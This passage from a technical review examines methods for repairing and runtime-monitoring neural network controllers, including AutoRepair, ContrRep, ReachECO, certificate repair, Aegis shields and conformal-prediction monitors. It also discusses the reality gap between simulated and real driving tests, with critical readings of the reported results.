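Each rule lowered the safety rate of two of the six controllers. Some of the changes are too small to mean much, since half a percentage point is only five runs in 1,000. But after repair with MinSat, the default rule, the safer cruise controller failed in almost a quarter of its drives, and Random made the other cruise controller considerably less safe.

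The paper reports that repair raised the test safety rate by 0.4 to 14.2 percentage points, to an average of 96.1%, when the best rule was chosen for each controller. Using one rule for all six controllers would have raised the average rate by at most 2.6 points, and the default rule would have lowered it by 0.4 points.

Choosing the best rule after seeing the test results does little harm here, although this kind of choice usually makes a method look better than it is. The safety rates in the 10,000 repair runs lead to the same six choices, so an engineer could have reached 96.1% without looking at the test runs. However, this requires repairing the controller with three rules, measuring all three versions and keeping the best, which takes more work than a single repair.

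It is also unclear how much the patches contribute. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the quality of the retraining may explain the drops. If retraining alone can lower a safety rate by 21 points, it might also raise one by chance. Retraining each network three times on the original, unrepaired runs and keeping the best version could test this. Without this comparison, and with only one published result per rule and controller, the differences between the rules are hard to interpret.

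Retraining may go wrong partly because the examples contradict each other. Two patches for similar drives may both be safe, one because it brakes early and gently and the other because it brakes late and hard. A network that learns the average may brake too gently to prevent either collision. But Random, which should produce the least consistent examples, was the best rule for three controllers, so contradictions can't be the whole explanation.

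A safety rate also hides regressions, because it combines repaired and newly broken runs in one number. With MinSat, the number of safe test runs for ACC#2 rose from 841 to 967. AutoRepair may have fixed 126 runs and broken none, or fixed all 159 unsafe runs and broken 33 safe ones. For ACC#1, at least 214 safe runs must have become unsafe. The original and repaired controllers ran on the same inputs, so publishing the number of runs that changed in each direction would have settled the question.

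Lyu and colleagues checked whether repair worsened other aspects of performance, such as distance driven, speed and ride comfort. After repair, ACC#2 drove almost as far and as fast as before, but AFC#2 controlled the air-to-fuel ratio less accurately.

In the best result, AFC#1 with the Random rule was safe in 99.6% of the test runs, which still leaves violations for a search to find. If one input in 250 causes a violation, 300 random simulations have about a 70% chance of finding at least one, and a guided search might do better.

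### Changing a few weights

*Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ContrRep, a tool that changes only a few of the network's weights, whereas retraining can change all of them. ContrRep takes as input the requirement, a set of passing and failing tests, and a list of suspect weights. It searches for new values for the suspect weights that make as many tests as possible pass. It does not need the missing labels, which would give the correct commands, because it evaluates each new set of weights by how the whole system behaves.

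The list of suspect weights normally comes from fault localisation, which looks for weights that are active during failures. Such methods usually find the faulty weights but also include some correct ones. To control for this, the experimenters built the list themselves instead of running a fault localisation method. They took controllers that passed all 100 tests, gave ten weights random new values, and supplied ContrRep with a list of those ten. In two further versions, they added two or four unaltered weights to the list.

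ContrRep uses differential evolution, an algorithm that creates new candidates by adding the difference between two existing candidates to a third. With ten suspects, it keeps 50 candidates over 50 generations and runs 100 tests on each candidate per generation, a total of 250,000 simulations. At 1.5 seconds each, these would take more than four days.

A faster version skips tests whose outcomes it can estimate from their original robustness. It first runs the failing tests, starting with the one closest to passing, and stops at the first one that still fails. It then runs the passing tests, starting with the one closest to failing, and stops at the first one that still passes. Suppose the failing tests have robustness values of −1, −3 and −8, and the passing ones 0.5, 2 and 9. If a candidate fixes the test at −1 but not the one at −3, the tool treats the test at −8 as a failure without running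 it. If the test at 0.5 still passes, the tool treats the tests at 2 and 9 as passes, so it runs three tests instead of six.

The shortcut reduced the number of simulations by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3. No case reached a factor of ten, although the paper describes the saving as an order of magnitude in seven of the 12 cases. Controllers repaired with the shortcut usually passed fewer tests than those repaired with the full search. The table shows the average share of tests passed over ten runs of the full search.

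| Controller | Before repair | 10 suspects | 12 suspects | 14 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, three layers of 15 | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| ACC, three layers of 30 | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| AFC, three layers of 15 | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| AFC, four layers of 15 | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% |

The averages rose in all 12 cases, but none reached the 100% that the controllers had achieved before the experimenters damaged them. One likely reason is that ContrRep lets each suspect weight vary only between half and twice its current value, so a weight can never change its sign. The experimenters had set the damaged weights to random values from the network's whole range, so some of the original values were probably outside the search range. The search then has to find other values that compensate for the damage.

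This may also explain why including suspect weights that weren't faulty sometimes helped. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, since ContrRep keeps five for each suspect. But four more weights also give the search more ways to compensate. The experiment increased the number of candidates and the number of weights together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

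The repairs broke almost none of the passing tests in the cruise controllers, but between 2% and 36% of them in the fuel controllers. ContrRep allows this because it maximises the total number of passing tests, so fixing two tests and breaking one counts as progress. An engineer may disagree if the broken test is an ordinary drive and the fixed ones are unusual. The search could penalise each broken test more heavily, and Lyu and colleagues plan a version that avoids regressions.

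The figures for the worst case of regressions are also inconsistent. For the four-layer fuel controller with 14 suspects, the paper reports that ContrRep repaired 37% of the 65 failing tests and preserved 64% of the 35 passing ones. That gives about 46 passing tests, but the average in the table above is 59.6.

A more general weakness is that the same 100 tests guided the search and measured its success. A set of weights may do well on these tests and fail on others, so AutoRepair's separate test runs are better evidence. It is also doubtful that real training errors are concentrated in ten weights. If a network brakes too late because its training data contained few emergencies, the cause may be spread over hundreds of weights rather than confined to a few.

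### Reachable sets

AutoRepair and ContrRep check the repaired controller with a finite number of runs. A proof has to cover every run from a range of starting states, and it usually does this with the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in after a given number of steps.

Computing the exact set is usually impossible, so verification tools calculate a simpler set that is certain to contain it, often a box. Suppose the gap between two cars is between 20 and 22 metres and is shrinking by 4 to 5 metres per second. If both cars keep their speeds, the gap one second later is between 15 metres (20 − 5) and 18 metres (22 − 4). The new box combines this range of gaps with the same range of closing speeds. It also contains some impossible states, such as a gap of 15 metres that is shrinking by only 4 metres per second. That gap would have had to start at 19 metres, which is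 below the original range.

The tool repeats the calculation for each control step and bounds the states the system can pass through between steps. If none of the boxes overlaps with the unsafe states, every run from the starting box is safe for that number of steps. If all the states in the new boxes were already in the previous ones, the system can't reach anything new, and the proof holds for all time. But an overlap doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe, because the unsafe part of the box may contain only states that the system can't reach.

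### Using a failed proof to repair the controller

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, which selects what to repair based on where such a proof fails. It works with controllers that divide the states into a finite grid of cells and give the same command everywhere in a cell. The experiments use differentiable weightless controllers, which engineers train like neural networks but can convert exactly into a circuit of small lookup tables. The grid makes the proof easier because the tool can determine the exact command for a whole box of states. It also allows local repairs, because changing the command in one cell leaves all other cells unchanged.

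ReachECO calculates the boxes forwards in time until one leads to an unsafe state. It then tries other commands in that box. If none avoids the danger, the tool goes back one step and looks for a command there that keeps the system safe for two steps, then goes back another step and looks for three safe steps, and so on. The car in the opening example needs two seconds of full braking to match the other car's speed. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, a tool that detects only the collision itself might have to go back about 20 steps.

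Longer searches quickly require much more computation. With 11 possible commands, there are 1,331 sequences of three commands but about 285 billion sequences of 11. ReachECO therefore collects states from which no command can prevent a violation and treats them as unsafe from then on. All such states form the losing set. If the whole set is known, ReachECO only has to look one step ahead, because any command that keeps the system out of the set leaves a way to remain safe.

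The repairs for different boxes may contradict each other. One box may require braking in a cell where another requires the car to keep its speed, but each cell can have only one command. ReachECO passes all the safe alternatives it has found for each box to a constraint solver, which looks for one command per cell that satisfies every box. It prefers solutions close to the original controller. If there is no solution, ReachECO goes back further in time. After each repair, it recalculates the boxes that the change affects.

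Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of the method:

- If ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is safe from all the starting states, either for the stated number of steps or for all time.
- ReachECO always stops, provided that the cells, commands and steps are finite in number and the solver finds a solution whenever one exists.
- If ReachECO tries every command and a controller on the same grid can pass the tool's own safety check, it finds a safe controller.

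Even with the third property, ReachECO may fail to repair a controller that has a safe version. The boxes may be too large to prove that a safe controller is safe, and trying every command is often too slow. In such cases, the tool may return "unknown".

### What the proofs covered and cost

The cruise control in this experiment has only two state variables, the gap and the relative speed, and the lead car drives at a constant speed. The only unsafe event is a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time from about 96% of the states in which the cars are approaching each other and a collision is still avoidable. This took 19 seconds on average when ReachECO started with only the definition of a collision and tried only full braking as an alternative command, and 2 seconds when it started with the complete losing set.

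Kresse and colleagues measured how much knowing the losing set helps on a smaller version, limited to starting gaps less than a third as large.

| Losing set | Commands tried | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 11 | 163 s |
| Collected during the search | 11 | 29 s |
| Partly computed in advance | 11 | 11 s |
| Collected during the search | Full braking only | 5 s |
| Completely known | 11 | 3 s |

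Restricting the search to full braking works for this task because braking is always the safest response to a slower car ahead. In a task where the controller has to steer around an obstacle on either side, an engineer may not be able to specify a single command in advance.

On the full-size version, ReachECO changed the commands in 8.2% of the cells with the losing set and in 12.6% without it. Retraining the same controllers on the failures a verification tool found, until they passed, also ended with a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed 96.9% of the cells. Continuing the reinforcement learning with rewards based on STL robustness didn't make any controller completely safe, even in sampled runs. ReachECO's repairs also increased the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so they didn't make the controllers worse at their normal task.

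In a second experiment, controllers had to dock a spacecraft at a target, which took more than 850 control steps. ReachECO verified three controllers, repairing them where needed, in 15 to 65 minutes. One had been safe in only 75.9% of sampled runs, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another needed no changes.

In a third example, a car had to steer between two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 sampled runs, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof succeeded for the new controller. Some of these cells almost never occurred in the sampled runs. They may contain rare violations that the sample missed, since 1,000 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Or the cells may already have been safe, and the proof may have failed only because of the size of the boxes.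 Kresse and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

The guarantee is much stronger than a safety rate, but the task is easier than AutoRepair's, whose cruise controllers had to keep a speed-dependent gap from a lead car that sped up and braked at random. The proof assumes that the lead car drives at a constant speed, so it doesn't cover braking. Covering it would require adding the lead car's speed and acceleration as state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge. An engineer with an ordinary neural network would also have to replace it with a grid-based controller before using ReachECO.

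### Repairing a proof after deployment

A safety proof can also become invalid because the surroundings change. For example, a rockfall may leave a new obstacle in the path of a mining robot whose controller was certified for the tunnel before the rocks fell. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that repairs the proof only near the obstacle.

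The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. It has to meet three conditions, where x′ is the state that follows x, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every state x that isn't unsafe

A run starts with a value of at most 0, and the third condition keeps it there. If λ is 0.9 and the current value is −2, the next value is at most −1.8. Every unsafe state has a positive value, so the run can never reach one. The certificate therefore proves safety for all time without calculating the reachable set step by step. In this method, B is a neural network.

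When a new obstacle appears, the old certificate may give it negative values, and the controller may drive straight into it. The method draws a box around the obstacle, often about twice its size, and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere outside the box. Inside, it tries three repairs in order of increasing cost:

1. Keep the controller and recalculate only the last layer of the certificate network.
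2. Adjust the controller and the last layer of the certificate together.
3. Retrain both for the states inside the box.

The first repair is fast because B is a weighted sum of the second-to-last layer's outputs. With the other layers fixed, the three conditions are linear in the unknown weights, so a standard solver can find those weights. The conditions apply to infinitely many states, but the method checks them only on a grid and adds a safety margin to cover the states in between. If a condition's value changes by at most 3 per unit of distance and no state is more than 0.01 from a grid point, a margin of 0.03 is enough.

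If the solver can't satisfy all the conditions, the remaining violations measure how far the attempt is from a valid certificate. The second repair adjusts the controller to reduce these violations, then solves for the weights again.

Whenever the system enters or leaves the box, the proof switches between the old and new certificates, and the value after the step must still be at most λ times the value before it, as within each region. To check this, the method calculates which states can cross the edge of the box and bounds the values of both certificates there. The check is necessary because two valid local proofs don't by themselves rule out a dangerous step between the regions.

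Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small control problems. The table shows how long the method took to handle the first and third new obstacles, and how long it took to retrain the whole controller and certificate for the first.

| Problem | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, third obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 11 s | 1,310 s |
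| Mountain car | 322 s | 29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 86 s | Failed within two hours |

The method succeeded for all five obstacles in each problem, while full retraining failed for every obstacle after the first. Later repairs were faster because they could start from a local certificate the method had already found. The paper reports that the method was 17.3 times faster than retraining on average, but this average covers only the three cases where retraining succeeded, with speedups of about 22, 26 and 3.5 times.

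After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than the original. Some loss is unavoidable if the direct route is blocked, so this figure doesn't show how much of the loss a better repair could have prevented.

The size of the box affects the repair. For the mountain car and the pendulum, a box 60% as large as the default was too small for a quick repair, probably because the controller had too little room to react. A box 40% larger required local retraining, which took about 7 minutes for the mountain car and 14 for the pendulum.

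The proof requires a correct model of the dynamics, a valid original certificate and a correct description of the new obstacle, which must not move. With several obstacles, the system must not be able to jump from one repair box into another in a single step. The size of the grid also limits the method. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points, but six need a trillion.

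The system also has to stay safe until the repair is complete. A mining robot can stop for 15 minutes, but a car on a motorway can't. For obstacles that soon disappear, Lv and colleagues consider it more suitable to override the controller when necessary than to change it. If the system meets the same obstacle repeatedly, a single repair can take less total time than repeated overrides. Over 200 runs of B1 with three new obstacles, the repairs took 96 seconds, while a monitor that checked and corrected the controller took 573 seconds.

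### Repairs that an engineer can read

Conventional control logic is easier to repair than a neural controller in one respect, because an engineer can read the change. Stateflow, a part of Simulink, represents such logic as a diagram of modes, with arrows that show when the system switches between them. FlowRepair, a tool for faulty Stateflow diagrams, searches for edits that make failing tests pass.

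If a cruise control brakes when the gap falls below 40 metres and a repair changes this number to 52, an engineer can see that the change only affects drives where the gap falls below 52 metres. The engineer can then test those drives and reject the change if the car brakes too often. If a repair instead changes a network weight from 0.31 to 0.47, nobody can tell from the numbers which drives it affects. ReachECO's patch is easier to inspect than a changed weight because it lists the cells it corrects and the correction for each, but with 3,309 cells it is harder to inspect than a single threshold.

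The methods differ in how much of the controller they change and in what an engineer knows about the result.

| Method | What changes | Evidence that the repair works | How regressions come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRepair | Potentially all weights | Safety rate in new random runs | Only if the overall safety rate falls |
| ContrRep | The suspect weights | The tests used for the repair | Repeating the tests that passed before |
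| ReachECO | Commands in some cells | Proof for the plant model and starting states | New proof for the whole system |
| Localised certificate repair | Certificate and, if necessary, controller near the obstacle | Proof for the old and new unsafe states | Check at the edge of the repaired region |
| FlowRepair | Conditions and actions in a diagram | Tests | Repeating the tests and reading the edit |

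A small change to the controller can cause a large change in behaviour. If a repaired cell makes the car brake earlier, the car then enters different cells, and some of these may contain unsafe commands that had no effect before because the car never reached them. ReachECO therefore has to recalculate the reachable set after each repair, and a developer without a proof has to simulate whole drives again.

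The proofs cover only regressions in safety, so engineers still have to measure comfort and performance separately, as Lyu and colleagues did for AutoRepair.

When a repair has no proof, the most informative check would be a new falsification search on the repaired controller. Repeating old tests reveals only the regressions that those tests trigger, and random runs rarely reach unusual situations. The evaluations of AutoRepair and ContrRep don't include a new falsification search, so they show how many sampled violations the repairs removed, but not how hard the remaining ones are to find.

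## Can a runtime monitor keep an unsafe controller safe?

An engineer who can't fully repair a neural controller can still override it using switching control. A monitor checks the system while it runs and, when it predicts a safety violation, switches to a fallback, usually a conventional controller. The network doesn't change, so the approach also works for a controller bought as a sealed component.

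According to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2020), such an override must replace the unsafe action, do so at the right time, and have a verified effect on the physical system. The right time depends on the fallback. When the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, a fallback that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop the gap closing, and one that brakes half as hard needs 20. If the warning comes when the gap is 15 metres, only the first can prevent a collision. The monitor must therefore give its warning while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

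A monitor that warns earlier usually raises more false alarms. Suppose danger follows one check in 1,000, and the monitor detects every case but also raises an alarm at 1% of the harmless checks. About 10 of every 11 alarms are then false. Each false alarm switches control to the fallback for a while, which loses the network's better performance and adds risk if the fallback is less safe than the network.

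### Mosaic's monitor

Mosaic's monitor runs the same query as the search on the abstract model every five seconds of simulated time. If the risk of reaching an unsafe state within ten steps is above 0.8, the conventional controller takes over.

At 0.1 seconds per step, the forecast covers only one second, so a check misses a danger that arises three seconds later. In the cruise control, a stricter rule partly makes up for this. The model labels a state unsafe if it breaks the speed-dependent gap rule, but the safety score below counts only gaps smaller than that rule's fixed distance. A warning can therefore come well before the gap is small enough to affect the score.

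Xie and colleagues ran nine neural controllers on 100 random inputs each and measured the share of time steps in which the system was safe and the share in which it performed well. For the cruise control, performing well means driving within 0.2 of the target speed. For the fuel control and the reactor, both scores measure how often the same error stays within a limit, and the limit is tighter for performance, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. Each cell of the table gives safety first and performance second.

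| Controller | Network alone | Network with monitor | Conventional controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC-DDPG | 98.8% / 29.3% | 98.8% / 31.3% | 97.4% / 64.8% |
| ACC-SAC | 93.0% / 93.9% | 95.6% / 94.4% | 97.4% / 64.8% |
| ACC-TD3 | 85.4% / 94.2% | 92.4% / 96.1% | 97.4% / 64.8% |
| ACC-DNN₁ | 51.1% / 91.0% | 97.5% / 63.6% | 97.4% / 64.8% |
| ACC-DNN₂ | 53.1% / 81.6% | 97.3% / 69.2% | 97.4% / 64.8% |
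| AFC-DNN₁ | 84.5% / 77.0% | 75.9% / 66.6% | 71.8% / 61.4% |
| AFC-DNN₂ | 78.6% / 69.0% | 70.0% / 60.4% | 71.8% / 61.4% |
| CSTR-DDPG | 83.6% / 69.9% | 100% / 100% | Not published |
| CSTR-TD3 | 100% / 96.4% | 100% / 100% | Not published |

The monitor improved safety most on ACC-DNN₁, but removing the network would have worked just as well. With the monitor, the car was about as safe as with the conventional controller alone and slightly worse at holding its speed. On ACC-DNN₂, the monitored system at least kept a performance advantage of about 4.5 percentage points over the conventional controller.

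ACC-TD3 is much better evidence. Safety rose by seven points, and the car still held its target speed in 96.1% of the time steps, compared with 64.8% for the conventional controller. Neither controller alone achieves this combination. The gain on ACC-SAC is similar but smaller.

On the fuel control, the monitor made both systems less safe. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the fallback, a conventional controller that scores worse than either network. That can explain the result on AFC-DNN₁, where the combination scored between its two controllers, but on AFC-DNN₂ the combination scored below both. It was less than two points below the conventional controller, which may be due to chance, but switching can also do harm because each controller has to continue from a state that the other produced.

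The monitor's large effect there is also puzzling. Its labels use a permitted deviation of 0.1, which the random runs in the falsification experiment almost never exceeded, so it should rarely have handed over. Either it used stricter labels than the preprint describes, or it raised many false alarms. The number of handovers would help settle this, but Xie and colleagues don't report it.

For the reactor, safety rose from 83.6% to 100% with the DDPG controller. Without the conventional controller's own scores, we can't tell whether this is another case like ACC-DNN₁, in which the safety comes entirely from the fallback.

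The preprint reports that both safety and performance increased in five experiments, but the safety score stayed the same in two of them. The scores are also averages over time steps, so they don't show how many drives became unsafe. A safety score of 97.5% means an average of about 1.2 unsafe seconds per 50-second drive, which could come from a brief lapse in every drive or a long one in a few.

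### What a check costs

A safety query took 0.10 seconds on average, compared with 35.75 seconds for a simulation, and Xie and colleagues call the overhead negligible. That is true in simulation, but a real car keeps moving while the query runs. Simulation time is also a poor measure of the time available on the road, since simulating a 30-second fuel control run with AFC-DNN₁ took 156 seconds, while simulating a 50-second drive with ACC-DDPG took less than eight seconds.

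It is better to compare the 0.10-second figure with the control period. It is probably the time per query, since it is almost the same for the 50-second drives and the shorter runs of the other systems. If so, one query takes as long as a whole control step, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres. This is acceptable for a check every five seconds but too slow for checking every command. The measurements also come from a powerful laptop, and they are averages, whereas a real-time system needs a limit on the slowest query.

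The query is always the same and the model has a finite number of cells, so an engineer could avoid much of this runtime computation by calculating the answer for every cell in advance and storing it in a table. The monitor would then only have to find the current cell.

### Shields that check every command

A runtime shield is a small program that sits between the network and the plant and replaces commands it classifies as unsafe. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present Aegis, a tool that generates such programs. For a quadcopter with angle η and angular velocity ω, the shield calculates a safe command

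κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

and uses it instead of the network's command c if the two differ by more than 0.59. When η is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, κ is −0.225. The shield lets a command of 0.1 through but replaces a command of 0.5.

Aegis finds these numbers in four steps:

1. Slightly change the state and the command, measure the effect, and fit linear equations to the plant's behaviour.
2. Calculate a linear controller with a standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which penalises both deviations from the target and large commands.
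3. Calculate the set of states from which this controller keeps the linear model safe forever. If the set doesn't include every permitted starting state, adjust the controller and repeat.
4. Choose the switching threshold with Bayesian optimisation, using simulations to count violations and interventions.

One test system is a pendulum that starts within 20 degrees of upright and must stay within 30. The first linear controller failed in the corner case where the pendulum started at 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second. Changing the controller's two coefficients from −1.902 and 1.000 to −1.913 and 0.989 kept the pendulum within the limit from all starting states.

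Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on eight systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The networks alone violated the requirements in 7.9% of runs on average, ranging from 0.7% for a line of four cars to 18.2% for the quadcopter. With Aegis, there were no violations. An older tool, VRL, also prevented all of them, but its shields predict the next state and evaluate a long polynomial, which takes about twice as much computing time. Aegis intervened 313 times per 1,000 runs on average, compared with 473 for VRL. (A summary in the paper gives 384, but the individual results average 313.)

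Shi and colleagues verify the linear controller only when it acts alone from the starting states in a linear model. Their proof doesn't cover a handover from a state that the network has reached, or commands just below the threshold. The only evidence for the complete system is the 1,000 simulated runs, which can't rule out rare failures. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the shields keep the systems safe at all times.

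The Aegis paper's own ablation study, which removes one part of the system at a time, shows how much depends on the switching threshold. With random thresholds, 11.7% of runs violated the requirements, compared with 7.9% when the network ran without a shield. The fallback was still the verified linear controller, which should have led to almost no violations if used all the time, so switching between the two controllers at the wrong moments must have caused additional failures.

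The formula for choosing the threshold doesn't put safety strictly first, either. With V violations, I interventions and V\* necessary interventions (those that prevent a violation), Aegis minimises

log(V + 1) − V\*/(I + 1)

Suppose one threshold allows no violations and gives a second term of 0.1, while another allows one violation and gives a second term of 0.9. With natural logarithms, their scores are −0.10 and −0.21, so the formula favours the threshold that allows a violation. Aegis avoided this outcome in the tests, but an engineer could rule it out by rejecting every threshold that allows a violation.

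Shielding also made the systems slower to reach a steady state. On average, the networks took 13.3 steps without shields and 23.6 with them, while the shields alone took 25.1. The networks therefore lost most of their speed advantage over the shields, which is surprising because the shields did not intervene in at least two-thirds of the runs in the safety test.

Aegis assumes that linear equations describe the plant well and that the safe region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two safe states never passes through an unsafe one. Limits on speed or angle usually define a convex region. The region isn't convex when a car may pass an obstacle on either side, because a straight line between safe positions on opposite sides can cross the obstacle.

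### Correcting and combining commands

A fallback can repair the network's command instead of switching to a fixed controller. *MORTAR* (2024) describes a tool that predicts the quality of each command and, if the command seems unsafe, uses the same predictions to search for a better one. This could preserve more of the network's performance than a full handover. But because the search selects commands by their predicted quality, it may choose one that the prediction model wrongly rates as safe.

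*SIEGE* (Song, Xie and Ma, 2023) instead combines several controllers in an ensemble. It groups the system's states by how well they satisfy each requirement, predicts from these groups which requirements are at risk, and uses these predictions when it combines the controllers. The framework includes several strategies for doing this and a version based on deep reinforcement learning.

Combining controllers suits systems in which one controller is good at keeping a safe gap and another at holding the speed. However, an ensemble has a safe fallback only if at least one member can recover from the current state. In the earlier experiments by Song and colleagues, the search algorithms found violations in half of the 16 hybrid controllers, so combining controllers doesn't by itself make a system safe.

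### Warnings with a stated error rate

Mosaic applies its threshold of 0.8 to a probability estimated by the abstract model, with no bound on the estimate's error. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a bound on future prediction errors from past ones.

Their monitor first predicts the rest of the run, for example with a recurrent neural network, and calculates the robustness of the predicted run. To find out how far to trust the result, it uses k recorded runs that played no part in training the predictor. For each one, it subtracts the actual robustness from the predicted robustness and sorts the differences. For an error rate δ, the limit C is the difference in position

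p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recorded runs and an error rate of 5%, C is the 95th smallest difference. Suppose it is 4 metres. If the predicted robustness of a new drive is 6 metres, the actual value is at least 2 metres with a probability of at least 95%, so the monitor can classify the drive as safe. If the prediction is 3 metres, the monitor can't rule out a violation and should hand over.

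Lindemann and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 recorded flights to calculate C and tested it on 100 others. The difference stayed within the limit in 96 flights, close to the intended 95%, and every flight that the monitor classified as safe was safe.

A second version of the method calculates a limit for the predicted state at every time step. This shows which part of a requirement is at risk, but requires dividing the error rate among the steps. For 200 steps and a total error rate of 5%, this version needs at least 3,999 recorded runs to give a finite limit, while the direct version needs 19.

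Both versions assume that the recorded runs and the new run come independently from the same distribution. This assumption fails if a car's monitor is calibrated on gentle traffic and the car then drives in a city where drivers brake harder. Switching to the fallback controller can also violate it, because recordings of the network in control don't represent a drive in which the fallback has already been in control for a while. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extend the approach to changes in the distribution.

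Even when the assumption holds, a 5% error rate is weaker than it sounds because it covers all runs, not just the dangerous ones. If 5% of runs are unsafe, a monitor could miss them all and still meet the guarantee, so the error rate has to be well below the share of unsafe runs. The guarantee also places no limit on false alarms, so a monitor that always hands over control would satisfy it.

The guarantee also applies to only one check at a time, and that check must be fixed in advance. Ten checks with an error rate of 5% each could together be wrong in up to half of all drives. To keep the total at 5%, an engineer can allow each check an error rate of 0.5%. This requires at least 199 recorded runs and usually a larger C, which leads to more handovers.

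## How well do simulated results carry over to the real system?

A simulated test can mislead engineers by raising a false alarm, where the simulated system fails but the real one would not, or by giving false confidence, where the simulated system passes but the real one would fail. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses these two terms in its survey of 235 studies.

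False confidence is usually worse than a false alarm, because the failure first appears in the real system, where it can injure someone. A false alarm mostly wastes engineers' time. It can also do harm if they repair the controller in response, since retraining a network on an impossible drive may change its commands in realistic ones.

False confidence is also harder to discover. An engineer can check a simulated failure by repeating that one test on the real system. To find a failure that the simulation missed, the engineer has to physically run tests that passed in simulation, and there are usually far too many of those to run them all.

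A guided search makes false alarms more likely because it looks for low robustness, whatever the cause. Suppose a simulator models tyre grip incorrectly in sharp bends, and one input in 10,000 fails only because of this error. With 300 random simulations, the chance of hitting such an input is about 3%. A guided search will move towards these inputs if it finds that robustness falls as bends get sharper. It then stops at this counterexample and may never reach a real failure elsewhere. Running the full simulator exposes a spurious counterexample from a surrogate, but only the real system can expose one caused by an error in the simulator itself.

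### Where the gap comes from

A simulated car can differ from a real one in what its sensors record, in how its motors and brakes respond, in the physics of its motion, and in how other road users behave. The survey sorts its 235 studies into slightly different categories:

| Aspect of the gap | What it covers | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the sensors record | 84 |
| Scenario | How the test represents the driving situation | 51 |
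| Actuation | Steering, braking, throttle and vehicle dynamics | 21 |
| Behaviour | Behaviour of traffic participants | 15 |
| Entire system | The gap as a whole | 22 |
| Several aspects | Combinations of the above | 42 |

Physics has no category of its own. The physics of the car's motion belongs to actuation, and that of its sensors to perception.

The survey's figure of 15 for behaviour understates how much attention the behaviour of other road users gets. A separate count by research target lists 50 studies on realistic traffic and 12 on pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The survey also applies the category inconsistently. It defines behaviour as that of traffic participants, but includes a study of how the tested car itself drives and lists a study on realistic traffic under "scenario".

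These counts show how much research each category receives, which may not match how many wrong test results it causes. A simulated image may look unlike a photograph without changing how the car steers. A delay of 50 milliseconds doesn't show in an image, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers a metre in that time, enough to fail a braking test it would otherwise pass by half a metre. To show that a difference matters, a study has to trace its effect from the sensor or motor through the car's behaviour to the test result. Few studies measure that last step. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as crashes, and only eight report how often the system passed or disengaged.

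### One small car, four kinds of test

The most direct way to measure the gap is to run the same test in simulation and in reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a Donkey Car, a small-scale vehicle with a camera and a depth sensor. It drove around indoor tracks a few metres across while motion-capture cameras recorded its position 100 times per second. The experimenters compared four kinds of test:

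- In simulation, the car, its sensors and the room are all virtual.
- With the vehicle in the loop, the real car drives, but its controller receives simulated sensor data.
- In mixed reality, the real car drives with real sensor data, into which the software inserts virtual objects.
- In a real test, nothing is virtual.

The study tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a DAVE-2 network that turns camera images into driving commands. It was trained on nearly 180,000 samples based on 50 laps of the real track. The modular system has no learned component. It groups the points from the depth sensor into obstacles and plans a path around them.

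In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections, where the car had plenty of warning. In the hard one, one obstacle stood in a bend and another just after it. The third scenario used a different room, with an unfamiliar track, floor and background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. In the first room, the experimenters repeated each real test at least five times and went on until four runs had succeeded. The table shows the number of failed runs.

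| System and scenario | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

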